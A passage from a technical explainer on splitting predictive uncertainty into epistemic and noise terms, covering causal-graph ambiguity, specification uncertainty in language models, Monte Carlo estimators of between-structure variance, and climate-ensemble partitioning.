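Milder versions of this example behave similarly. Suppose the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. The epistemic term is then 0.531 bits and the noise term is 0.469, the same values as for the two structures with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. More labels at X = 0 leave both terms unchanged. One label at X = 1 reduces the epistemic term to 0.211 bits on average, and a second reduces it to 0.120.

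If even a small fraction of training inputs fall at X = 1, the usual definition becomes correct in the limit of infinite data, but getting close may take an impractical number of examples. If one input in 10,000 falls there, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples.

Young also finds that more training data can raise the epistemic term on average. This is consistent with the rule above because the quantity that rises corresponds to only the between-structure part of that term. The example uses a Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution over whole curves. Two versions of the model are identical where the training inputs lie but differ in amplitude beyond them. As the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples, the mutual information between the outcome and the version rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.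 J identifies only the version here, so the calculation counts uncertainty about the curve as noise. When the curve is also treated as unknown, the full epistemic term cannot rise on average.

Between-structure variance can rise in the same way. Before any data arrive, two growth models may predict the same yield for an exceptionally wet year because each has a wide range of possible parameters. Records from ordinary years then narrow those ranges, and the two predictions for the wet year move apart.

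Young anticipates the objection that nobody takes the training-data definition literally and that most practitioners mean only that some data could remove the uncertainty. Young accepts this weaker definition but points out that it is incomplete without saying which data, and argues that common practice assumes more of the same kind. Researchers often validate a method by showing that its epistemic estimate falls as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did, and in one widely used method the decline is built into the formula.

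Young's argument is weaker against active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people label. If the algorithm could request a label at X = 1, it would do so immediately, because its epistemic uncertainty is highest there. The argument applies when the algorithm can choose only among inputs from the training source.

Increasing the sample size also provides a partial test of whether the training data are informative about the question. If the epistemic term falls significantly as data accumulate, they must be. Young's version of the test detected a fall in all ten runs on a problem with informative data and in none of ten runs on a problem without such data. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a very slow decline looks the same. The test also requires a reliable estimate of the epistemic term, and Young proves that disagreement within a deep ensemble may not provide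 one.

### Causal graphs that fit the same data

More observational data may also fail to distinguish between rival causal graphs. Suppose fields with moister soil also have denser crops. Moisture may promote growth, or a dense crop may shade the soil and keep it moist. If both variables are standardized and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, either direction of causation can produce exactly this pattern, so a survey cannot distinguish the two graphs, however many fields it covers.

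Suppose a grower asks how dense the crop would be if irrigation raised soil moisture to 2. If moisture affects density, the expected density is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, with a noise variance of 0.64. If density affects moisture, irrigation doesn't change density, so the expected density is 0, with a noise variance of 1. With equal weights on the two graphs, the noise term is 0.82 and the between-structure variance is 0.36. A larger survey makes the estimated correlation more precise, but the between-structure variance stays at 0.36.

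An experiment can remove the uncertainty about the graph, so in Young's terms it is mechanism-reducible. If the grower irrigates ten fields to that level and measures the crops, the results will typically favour the correct graph by more than a thousand to one.

The uncertainty also depends on the question. If the grower instead finds a field whose soil is naturally at 2, both graphs predict a crop density of 1.2. The between-structure variance for that forecast is zero, although the grower still does not know which graph is right.

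A Markov equivalence class is a group of graphs that observational data cannot distinguish. The 25 possible graphs of three variables fall into 11 such classes, the largest of which contains six graphs. Extra assumptions can sometimes separate the members of a class. For example, a curved relationship or non-normal noise may reveal the direction of an arrow.

Without such assumptions, the relative weights inside a class should stay at their prior values. Bayesian model averaging then still includes the uncertainty, but the size of the epistemic term depends permanently on the prior. If the grower had given the two graphs prior weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the between-structure variance would be 0.23 instead of 0.36, and no survey would change it. Careless parameter priors can cause a different error by favouring one of two equivalent graphs, so that its weight changes as data arrive even though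 the data contain no evidence about direction.

### When "irreducible" noise shrinks

Noise can shrink too if the forecaster measures something new, as counting the day's visitors did for the shop's sales forecast. Suppose the right model is known and u is an additional feature. The law of total variance gives

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, u)] + Var(E[y | x, u])

The first term on the right is the noise that remains after the measurement, and the last is the part that u explains. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in this way, but collecting more examples with the same features cannot.

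When Hüllermeier and Waegeman call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, they assume that the inputs, outcomes and family of models stay fixed. They add that extra input dimensions lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. This happens often, but not always. In a linear regression with known noise variance σ² and a flat prior, the epistemic term averaged over the n training inputs is pσ²/n, where p is the number of coefficients. The dry plot's forecast uses only an average, so p is 1 and the epistemic term is 0.025.

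Adding a single informative feature can reduce both the aleatoric and epistemic terms. Suppose soil moisture at sowing explains 64% of the variation in yield. Including it lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.36, and the epistemic term falls to 0.018 even though p rises to 2. If the grower needed ten features to explain the same 64%, the epistemic term would rise to 0.099.

In *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025) use the epistemic and noise terms to decide what information to collect next. In one application, a diagnostic classifier starts with a patient's medical record, the cheapest source, and uses conformal prediction to produce a set of diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen average probability. If the set contains a single diagnosis, the procedure stops. Otherwise, if the epistemic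 term is at least as large as the noise term, the procedure obtains labels for more training cases similar to the patient. If the noise term is larger, it adds the next source of information, such as laboratory tests or microbiological cultures.

The comparison assumes that the two terms share a scale and matter equally. It can also lead to a useless test, because a large noise term does not show that the next test will explain any of it. Choosing well requires estimating how much of the noise term the test would explain, Var(E[y | x, u]), and how much the test would cost.

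When people label the same text differently, researchers usually count the variation as data noise, but clearer instructions may reduce it. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) uses this case to argue that where an uncertainty comes from is a separate question from whether it can be reduced.

Language models add another case, because a user can clarify an ambiguous question without retraining the model. "Who won the race?" may have a certain answer once the user says which race. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate this uncertainty from the rest. Let Z be what the user means and Θ the unknown model. For a given question and training set, total entropy splits into

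H(Y) = H(Y | Z, Θ) + I(Y; Z | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

The terms are, in order, residual noise, specification uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty. Specification uncertainty is the expected benefit of learning what the user means. Suppose a user asks who won a race and is equally likely to mean either of two races with different winners. If the model assigns probability 1 to the correct winner of each race, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it specification uncertainty.

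Records of questions and answers are not enough to separate specification uncertainty from residual noise. If two answers each occur half the time, the question may have two meanings, or the outcome may be random even when the meaning is clear. Vashurin and colleagues therefore used another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to generate five possible clarifications of each input.

They then tested which measure best detected three problems: passages with key information removed, ambiguous questions and wrong answers. The table gives results for an ensemble based on the small language model Gemma E2B. Each score is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen problem case above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

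| Measure | Missing information | Ambiguous question | Wrong answer, with a passage | Wrong answer, without a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Residual noise | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Total uncertainty without clarifications | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The new term helps most with ambiguous questions, where total uncertainty is no better than chance. It has a modest advantage when information is missing, and total uncertainty remains the best of these measures for detecting wrong answers. The method also underestimates specification uncertainty if the generated clarifications are less varied than what users mean.

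Researchers disagree about what to call the uncertainty that clarification removes. Hou and colleagues (2024), who proposed an earlier clarification-based method, called it aleatoric because it comes from the input, and called the remainder epistemic. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that uncertainty is not irreducible if asking the user a question can remove it. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce, and they count a clarifying question as an experiment. Vashurin and colleagues also call the clarifiable part aleatoric, relative to the original wording, but reject Hou and colleagues' label for the remainder. An outcome can be random even when the question is clear and the model is perfect, and calling that randomness epistemic would encourage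 developers to keep working on a model they cannot improve.

### Should researchers keep the distinction?

One response to these cases is to accept, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen do, that the distinction depends on the model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what counts as knowledge.

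Physics limits this argument. Haußmann and colleagues agree that a die roll is random only for a model that ignores the die's exact motion. But in standard quantum mechanics, the timing of radioactive decay is random by physical law, so no richer model could predict it. "Aleatoric" therefore covers both noise that a better model could explain and noise that no model could. A forecaster can use the same variance formula for both, but has reason to look for new features only for the die.

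Other researchers think two terms are too few. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues criticise the assumption that variation across a model's parameters shows how much of its uncertainty is reducible. The 2025 conference version argues that researchers also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for predictive performance and for the spread of the data, and so confuse quantities that they should keep apart. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) explains the proposed alternative, which defines predictive uncertainty as the loss a forecaster expects after making the best decision its beliefs allow, and epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which a stated plan for collecting data should reduce that loss.

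For squared error, this definition of epistemic uncertainty gives Var(E[m | D, D′]), the expected fall in the epistemic term derived above. In Young's example, this is zero if the plan is to collect more labels at X = 0, and 0.25 if the plan is to collect one label at X = 1. The definition avoids Young's inconsistency because the epistemic uncertainty it assigns to a prediction depends on which data would be collected next.

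Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment*, consider the traditional division too limited for language-model agents that converse with users. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* shows that popular definitions contradict one another. For example, if a coin has either two heads or two tails, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by how much the plausible models disagree, but almost zero when measured by how many there are. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, want a third term for uncertainty about the domain where people use the model.

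The main defence of the distinction is a position paper that Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues published in May 2026, *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Vashurin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the position paper, it argues that the division depends on the information available in a given setting, including the input features and whether a user can clarify an ambiguous prompt. On this view, a change in an uncertainty's category when the setting changes is not evidence against the distinction. Alamri and colleagues report that the paper attributes the known problems to the limitations of current mathematical frameworks.

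The defenders and most of the critics agree that reducibility depends on the setting. They disagree largely about whether two terms are enough once the setting is fixed. Whichever side is right, the variance split remains exact for a numerical forecast with a stated list of structures. But a forecaster can't decide what to do next from the size of the epistemic term alone. The grower who reports a between-structure variance of 0.36 for the irrigated field still has to choose between a larger survey and an experiment. The expected reduction in that variance is zero for the survey and close to 0.36 for the experiment.

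## How does random sampling of structures estimate the epistemic term?

An analyst can average over three structures by hand, but real problems have far more. Eaton and Murphy (2012), in *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC*, put the number of loop-free graphs on just nine variables at about 1.2 quadrillion. Random sampling replaces the sum over every structure with an average over a few hundred or a few thousand of them. If the analyst can draw from the posterior, which is a hard problem in itself, the procedure is short:

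1. Draw a structure S from p(S | D).
2. Draw one set of parameters θ from p(θ | S, D).
3. Record the mean m and the noise variance v that this model predicts at the input of interest.
4. Repeat until there are K pairs of m and v.

The two terms are then approximately

noise term ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ vₖ

epistemic term ≈ (1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ (mₖ − m̄)²

where m̄ is the plain average of the recorded means. Steps 1 and 2 together draw a whole model from the posterior, so the recorded means have exactly the distribution whose variance is the epistemic term. In the example with structures A, B and C, the two estimates approach 4 and 4.13 as K grows.

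The divisor is K − 1 because m̄ comes from the same draws and so lies closer to them than the true average does. Dividing by K, the default in the Python library NumPy, multiplies the estimate by (K − 1)/K, which makes it too small on average. This hardly matters with 1,000 draws, but with five it reduces the estimate from 4.13 to 3.30.

### Which draws need weights?

The formulas contain no posterior probabilities because the sampling already draws each structure in proportion to its posterior probability. Among 100 draws, about 50 will be structure A, 30 B and 20 C. An analyst who also weights each draw by its structure's posterior probability counts the probabilities twice, which lowers the mean forecast from 11.6 to 11.0 and the between-structure variance from 3.64 to 2.58.

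Structures that are listed rather than sampled need weights. If the analyst lists A, B and C and fits each once, every structure appears once however probable it is, so the variance has to use the posterior weights, as in the earlier calculation that gave 3.64. Equal weights would change the mean to 12.3 and the variance to 4.22. The variance doesn't need the K − 1 divisor, because a complete list is not a sample.

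In general, each sampled structure is weighted by its posterior probability divided by the probability that the method produces it. Eaton and Murphy describe a case where these probabilities differ. Some samplers first draw an ordering of the variables and then a graph whose arrows respect it, which over-represents graphs that fit many orderings. The graph 1 ← 2 → 3 fits two orderings, while 1 → 2 → 3 fits only one. Observational data cannot distinguish these graphs, yet with an otherwise flat prior the first is drawn twice as often. Weighting each draw by one over the number of orderings its graph fits removes the distortion, but counting the orderings of a large graph is extremely hard. Eaton and Murphy criticise an earlier approximation that counted only the orderings in the sample.

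Most samplers produce a Markov chain, in which each structure is a random modification of the one before. *A subsampling approach for Bayesian model selection* (2022) describes two ways to weight these structures. The simpler way is to weight each structure by its visit frequency, which is the share of steps the chain spends there. The other is to keep one copy of each distinct structure the chain reached, weight it by p(D | S) · p(S), and rescale the weights to sum to one. This "renormalised" estimate requires the marginal likelihood of each structure, which is not always available.

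Both estimates converge to the right answer, but visit frequencies converge much more slowly, according to *A Bayesian binomial regression model with latent Gaussian processes* (2020). In the running example, twenty independent draws include all three structures 99% of the time, and the renormalised between-structure variance is then exactly 3.64. The estimate from frequencies has a standard error of about 0.95, because the shares of A, B and C still vary by chance. In a large model space, frequencies may need an impractical number of steps, according to *Bayesian Variable Selection on Model Spaces Constrained by Heredity Conditions* (2013).

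However, renormalising gives every structure that the chain missed a probability of zero. *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces* (2011) notes that these structures generally have very low probability, so a search can concentrate on the probable ones. This focus is reasonable for finding the best structures but riskier for estimating a variance. If the search misses C, the renormalised estimate is 0.94 instead of 3.64, and refining the weights of A and B doesn't correct the error.

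### What each shortcut estimates

Analysts often record something other than the mean prediction for one parameter draw, and the variance across draws then estimates a different quantity. The table gives the value each version of the variance approaches in the running example as the number of structure draws grows.

| Recorded for each structure draw | Variance across draws | Value |
|---|---|---|
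| Predicted mean, one parameter draw | structure + parameters | 4.13 |
| Predicted mean, averaged over 10 parameter draws | structure + parameters/10 | 3.69 |
| Exact mean, with parameters averaged out | structure | 3.64 |
| Predicted mean at the best-fit parameters | roughly structure | about 3.64 |
| One simulated outcome | structure + parameters + noise | 8.13 |
| Average of 10 simulated outcomes, new parameters each time | structure + (parameters + noise)/10 | 4.09 |
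| Average of 10 simulated outcomes, same parameters throughout | structure + parameters + noise/10 | 4.53 |

A common approach is to fit each candidate structure once and compare the fitted predictions, but this leaves out parameter uncertainty. The omitted uncertainty is only 0.49 here, but the omission would be serious if the data left the parameters very uncertain. The best-fit prediction also only approximates the average over parameters, and the two can differ noticeably when the prediction is a nonlinear function of the parameters.

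One parameter draw per structure is enough to estimate the full epistemic term. Averaging over more draws makes the recorded mean more stable, but it also averages away the parameter uncertainty that the analyst wants to measure. Any extra computing time is better used to sample more structures.

Simulating one outcome per draw is enough to estimate the total predictive variance, and so to build a prediction interval. Dustin and Clarke built intervals this way in their comparison of five regression methods. They simulated 100,000 outcomes, drawing from each method in proportion to its stacking weight, and took the 2.5% and 97.5% points. Without a record of which method produced each outcome, the simulated outcomes would not show how much of the interval's width came from disagreement between the methods.

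The figure of 4.09 estimates the between-structure variance, with some noise and parameter variance left in. It is close to the full epistemic term of 4.13 only by coincidence. With two outcomes per structure it would be about 5.9, and with 100 it would be 3.68.

### Removing the leftover noise

Some models can only be simulated, with no formula for the mean outcome, so the analyst has to estimate each structure's mean from a limited number of runs. Suppose the analyst simulates n outcomes for each structure drawn, with new parameters each time. The average for a structure equals its true mean μ plus an error. If τ² is the variance of a single outcome within that structure, the error has variance τ²/n. By the law of total variance, the variance of the averages is

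Var(average) = Var(μ) + E[τ²]/n

The first term on the right is the between-structure variance. The second is a bias, and drawing more structures does not reduce it. In the example, τ² averages 4 + 0.49 = 4.49, so ten outcomes per structure leave a bias of 0.449. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) derives the same expression for computer simulations in general. Engineers use this expression to find which uncertain input contributes most to the variance of a simulation's output.

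The simulated outcomes also contain the information needed to remove the bias. Their spread around their own group's average, calculated with a divisor of n − 1, is an unbiased estimate of τ² for that structure. This gives the correction

between-structure variance ≈ (variance of the group averages) − (average within-group variance)/n

which in the example is 4.09 − 4.49/10 = 3.64. Sun, Apley and Staum (2011), in *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*, introduced this estimator, in a form that also allows groups of different sizes. What it estimates depends on how the analyst simulated the outcomes. If all ten outcomes in a group share one parameter draw, the within-group variance contains only noise, and the correction gives 4.53 − 0.4 = 4.13, the full epistemic term.

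With the correction, groups can be very small. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, uses only two outcomes per structure, y and y′. Their errors are independent, so the only thing that makes the two rise and fall together is the structure they share, and their covariance across structures is the between-structure variance. The estimate takes one line of code:

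between-structure variance ≈ (1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ (yₖ − ȳ) · (y′ₖ − ȳ′)

Smaller groups let the analyst draw more structures for the same number of simulated outcomes. Suppose the analyst can simulate 1,000 outcomes in the running example. Without the correction, Zhang and Chen's formula for the best compromise between bias and random error gives about 75 structures with 13 outcomes each, and the typical error is about 0.64. Goda's estimator, with 500 structures and two outcomes each, has a typical error of about 0.37. The advantage grows with the number of outcomes, because halving the error takes about eight times as many outcomes without the correction but only four times as many with it. These comparisons count only simulated outcomes, so larger groups make sense if fitting a new structure takes hours and simulating from it takes seconds.

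The corrected estimate can be negative. If all the structures truly predicted the same mean, Goda's estimator would be negative about half the time. If an analyst replaces negative values with zero at many inputs and averages the results, the upward bias returns. The correction also needs independent outcomes. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads random inputs evenly over their range to reduce error, makes the outcomes dependent. Zhang and Chen show that it can undermine the correction unless the number of outcomes per structure grows with the budget.

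### How many draws are enough?

Even when each structure's mean is known exactly, a random sample of structures gives only an approximate variance. For K independent draws, the relative standard error of the between-structure estimate is roughly

√((κ − 1)/K)

where κ is the kurtosis of the structures' means, their average fourth-power distance from the overall mean divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few improbable structures lie far from the rest.

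In the running example, κ is about 2.27 and the true epistemic term is 3.64. The standard error of the estimated term is about 2.2 with five draws and 0.41 with 100. Reducing it to a tenth of the true value takes about 130 draws. The noise term has no sampling error here because every structure predicts the same noise variance.

The standard error of 2.2 understates how misleading five draws can be. The draws miss structure C with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, in which case the estimate averages 0.94 and is at most 1.2, whatever the mix of A and B. When the sample includes C, the estimate averages about 5.0. The estimator is unbiased, but a single analyst will probably get a figure that is much too low or somewhat too high. About 3% of the time, all five draws are the same structure, so the estimated between-structure variance is zero. Analysts also usually use the same five structures for every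 forecast, so one who misses C misses it at every input, and averaging the estimates over thousands of inputs does not help.

Rarer structures need many more draws. Suppose one structure has a probability of 0.99 and a second, with a very different prediction, has 0.01. A sample of 100 misses the second one 37% of the time, and the standard error of the estimated variance is about as large as the variance. Reducing that error to a tenth of the variance would take almost 10,000 draws.

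Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent draws. The effective sample size measures the loss:

K_eff = K / (1 + 2 · Σₜ ρₜ)

where ρₜ is the correlation between values t steps apart. Suppose a chain stays at its current structure with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior. Then ρₜ is 0.9ᵗ, the correlations sum to 9, and the effective sample size is K/19. The analyst needs 1,900 steps to match the precision of 100 independent draws.

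The correlation must be that of the quantity being estimated, which for a variance is the squared distance (mₖ − m̄)². Software that reports an effective sample size for the mean forecast may give a very different number. A more serious problem is that the calculation uses only structures the chain has reached. In the example just given, a chain of 50 steps has a 30% chance of never reaching C, compared with about 1 in 70,000 for 50 independent draws. A chain that missed C but moved back and forth between A and B could still have an effective sample size that looks adequate. Running several chains from different starting points is a better check, because they may give different answers if some have missed a structure. Eaton and Murphy ran 25 chains for each sampler on a five-variable problem, and the early results varied widely between chains.

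### Mutual information from a small sample

When the outcome is categorical, the analyst can draw K models and apply the entropy split to their predictions. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) explains why this "plug-in" estimate of mutual information, the epistemic term, is too low on average when K is small. The average entropy of the individual predictions is unbiased. But the averaged prediction varies randomly around its true value, and because entropy is concave, that variation lowers the expected entropy of the averaged prediction. The epistemic term is the difference between these two entropies, so it is too low by the same amount.

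The two equally probable structures that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a true mutual information of 0.531 bits. Two random draws pick the same structure half the time, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise it is 0.531, so the average is only 0.27. With five draws the average rises to 0.43. An analyst who compared an ensemble of two with an ensemble of five would, on average, see the estimated epistemic uncertainty rise by more than half, although the posterior was the same.

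A variance calculated with a divisor of K has the same kind of bias, and multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes it exactly. No such factor works for entropy in general. Christensen and colleagues instead use the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate K times, leaving out one model each time, and uses the change to estimate the bias:

corrected = K · (estimate from all K) − (K − 1) · (average of the leave-one-out estimates)

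In the example, the corrected estimate from five draws averages 0.54 bits, close to the true 0.531. Individual estimates can still be implausible. With two draws, the corrected estimate is either 0 or 1.06 bits, and 1.06 exceeds the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question. When Christensen and colleagues applied the correction to image classifiers, the average epistemic estimate no longer changed much as they added networks, except when there were fewer networks than classes.

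The exception arises because the plug-in estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of draws or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With five draws, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is at most 2.3 bits, even for a problem with 1,000 classes, where the theoretical maximum is almost 10 bits.

Small samples also distort the split when total uncertainty is low. Suppose models with 98% of the posterior probability predict with certainty that an image shows a cat, and the other 2% predict with certainty that it shows a dog. The total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, all of it epistemic. Five draws all predict "cat" 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. If the draws disagree, the estimate is at least 0.72 bits. Five draws can never give the right answer, because any five predictions with a total uncertainty of 0.14 bits must include at least 0.09 bits of aleatoric uncertainty.

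### Single runs and repeated runs of climate models

Climate projections face the problem of leftover noise on a large scale. A climate model simulates chaotic weather, so two runs of the same model with slightly different starting conditions give different temperatures for the 2040s. Climate scientists call this internal variability. Models also differ in their "forced response", which is how they respond to the same greenhouse gas emissions apart from chaotic fluctuations. Mansfield and Christensen (2026), in *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models*, class internal variability as aleatoric and uncertainty about a model's structure and parameters as epistemic, but add that the distinction is not sharp.

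For a long time, most modelling centres contributed only one or a few runs to international comparisons. The variance across single runs of different models combines noise and disagreement, as in the row for one simulated outcome in the table above, where 4 of the 8.13 comes from noise and 4.13 from disagreement. With one run per model, there is no within-group variance to subtract. In 2009, Hawkins and Sutton worked around this by fitting a smooth fourth-order polynomial in time to each run, treating the curve as the forced response and the residual as internal variability. But some natural fluctuations last for decades, and the curve follows them too, so part of the noise ends up in the estimate of model disagreement.

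Repeated runs remove the need for that assumption. In a large ensemble, scientists run one model many times, changing only the starting conditions. The average over the runs estimates the forced response, and the variance between runs estimates internal variability, as *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) explains. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) calls such ensembles an essential tool for measuring internal variability.

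Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, used seven large ensembles of 16 to 100 runs to check the older method. They applied the polynomial fit to each run as if it were the only one available, then compared the result with the split based on the whole ensemble. The potential error was below 20% for global averages but reached 50% for regional quantities such as temperature in the British Isles or rainfall in the Sahel, because averaging over a smaller area cancels less of the natural variability.

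The split matters for deciding where to spend research money. For annual mean temperature, internal variability plays a large role over roughly the first 15 years, and disagreement between models dominates after 30 to 40 years, according to *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events*. Better models would therefore do little to narrow a near-term forecast but could narrow a later one. Lehner and colleagues also include uncertainty about future emissions, which becomes the largest source of uncertainty in global temperature by about mid-century. Draper assigned probabilities to his oil-price scenarios, but Lehner and colleagues assign none to the emissions scenarios, so the variance across scenarios depends on which ones researchers chose to run.

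Lehner and colleagues measured model disagreement as the variance of the seven ensemble averages, without subtracting the noise left in those averages. If internal variability were the same in every model, that noise would be about 3% of the internal variance for ensembles of these sizes. This is negligible where the models disagree strongly, but it would matter where their forced responses are almost the same.

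Lehner and colleagues' figure for model disagreement also includes some parameter uncertainty, because each modelling centre tunes its own model and submits one version, which resembles drawing one parameter setting per structure. Separating structural from parameter uncertainty would require every centre to run its model with many parameter settings, and they note that such ensembles do not exist for the full set of models.

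More runs of the same seven models would not reduce the sampling error that comes from having only seven models. If the models were independent draws from a normal distribution of possible forced responses, a variance estimated from seven of them would have a relative standard error of 58%, however many times each was run. With the 28 models of an earlier international comparison, it would be 27%. The models are also not draws from a posterior. They are the ones that research centres happened to build, which Lehner and colleagues call "an ensemble of opportunity". An equally weighted variance therefore measures how much the available models differ, but the weights need not match the probability that each model is right.

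## How well can a posterior over many structures be approximated?

A random sample of structures gives the right epistemic term only if it comes from the posterior. For most problems, analysts cannot sample from the posterior exactly, so they sample from an approximation. More draws reduce the sampling error but not the error in the approximation.

Causal graphs are useful for measuring that second error because, with few variables, a computer can list every graph. Five variables allow 29,281 directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which are graphs without loops. The exact posterior can then be computed whenever the marginal likelihood has a closed formula, as it does for linear relationships with normal noise and for categorical variables, given suitable parameter priors. Six variables allow 3.8 million graphs and seven about 1.1 billion, so researchers usually make exact comparisons with five.

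### How an error in the posterior changes the variance

Let p be the exact posterior over structures and q an approximation. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ · Σₖ |p(Sₖ) − q(Sₖ)|

which is the share of probability that someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose both distributions use the same predicted mean μₖ for each structure, and that all these means lie within a range of width R.

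A variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed point. If c is the average of the means under q, then

Var_p(μ) ≤ E_p[(μ − c)²] and Var_q(μ) = E_q[(μ − c)²]

The point c lies within the range, so every squared distance (μ − c)² is between 0 and R². Moving a share d of the probability can therefore change the average squared distance by at most d · R², so Var_p(μ) exceeds Var_q(μ) by no more than that. The same argument with p and q exchanged gives

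|Var_p(μ) − Var_q(μ)| ≤ d · R²

If an analyst drops structure C from the running example, d is 0.2 and R is 5, so the between-structure variance can change by at most 5. It actually falls by 2.70, from 3.64 to 0.94.

The bound is nearly tight when the missing structure is rare and makes an extreme prediction. Suppose structures with a combined probability of 0.98 all predict 10, and one structure with a probability of 0.02 predicts 30. The between-structure variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 20² = 7.84. An approximation that omits the rare structure gives a variance of zero, although d is only 0.02. Its error is therefore 7.84, just under the bound of 8.

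The bound is also useless for poor approximations. The variance of a distribution within a range of width R is at most R²/4, which occurs when half of the probability is at each end. Once d is 0.25 or more, the bound therefore allows every variance possible in that range.

### Keeping only the best structures

The simplest approximation keeps the most probable structures, discards the rest and rescales the remaining weights. Madigan and Raftery called their version Occam's window, and suggested discarding any structure less than 1/20 as probable as the most probable one. They also dropped complex structures that were less probable than a simpler one.

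Tian, He and Ram (2012), in *Bayesian Model Averaging Using the k-best Bayesian Network Structures*, found the k most probable graphs exactly and calculated their total posterior probability. The last column of the table shows how many times more probable the best graph was than the kth.

| Data set | Variables | Records | Graphs kept | Share of the posterior | Best / worst kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
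| Nursery | 9 | 12,960 | 100 | 1.000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tic-tac-toe | 10 | 958 | 1,000 | 0.759 | 22,000 |
| Letter | 17 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.156 | 1.02 |
| Synthetic | 15 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.000003 | 2,400 |
| Zoo | 17 | 101 | 100 | 0.00000001 | 1.5 |

For this method, d is exactly one minus the share of the posterior kept. The 100 best graphs are as good as the full posterior for the nursery data. For tic-tac-toe, however, d is 0.24, and even 1,000 graphs leave the variance almost unconstrained.

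The synthetic data show why a cutoff of 20 is unsafe. The 100 graphs include every graph within a factor of 20 of the best, yet they hold about three millionths of the posterior. Almost all of the probability is spread over an enormous number of individually improbable graphs. The 100 graphs still recovered the edges of the network that generated the data almost as well as a full average did, so the discarded graphs must have had largely the same edges as the retained ones. A variance estimate also requires the discarded graphs to make similar predictions.

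### Markov chains over graphs and orderings

A Markov chain can reach graphs outside any short list. At each step, the sampler proposes to add, delete or reverse one arrow, and accepts or rejects the change according to the ratio of the two graphs' posterior probabilities. The sum over all graphs in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels from this ratio, so the sampler doesn't need to compute it. As the chain runs longer, the fraction of steps it spends at each graph converges to that graph's exact posterior probability.

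Running these chains for long enough may be impractical. Eaton and Murphy report that the chains explore poorly with more than about ten variables because each step is so small. Two probable graphs may differ by several arrows, with only improbable graphs between them, and a chain can then stay near one of the two for the whole run.

Other samplers move through orderings of the variables, for example by swapping two variables. Ten variables have 3.6 million orderings, compared with about 10¹⁸ graphs. For a given ordering, each variable's parents must come before it, and choosing one variable's parents doesn't restrict the choice for another. A computer can therefore sum over all the compatible graphs quickly. The drawback, described in the last section, is that this approach favours graphs that fit many orderings.

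Dynamic programming avoids sampling by reusing intermediate results to sum over all orderings, which gives the exact probability of every edge. On a laptop in 2007, Eaton and Murphy's program took six minutes for 20 variables. But the method has the same bias, and it cannot give the probability that one variable affects another through any chain of arrows, which is needed to forecast what an intervention will do.

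Eaton and Murphy combined the two approaches in a sampler that uses the exact edge probabilities to propose entirely new graphs, then corrects for the biased prior in the accept-or-reject step. On a five-variable network, the sampler's edge probabilities approached the exact ones faster than the other samplers' did. On a 20-variable network with 10,000 records, it recovered both edges and paths significantly better than the other samplers when each ran for 200 seconds.

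### Bootstrap, variational and particle methods

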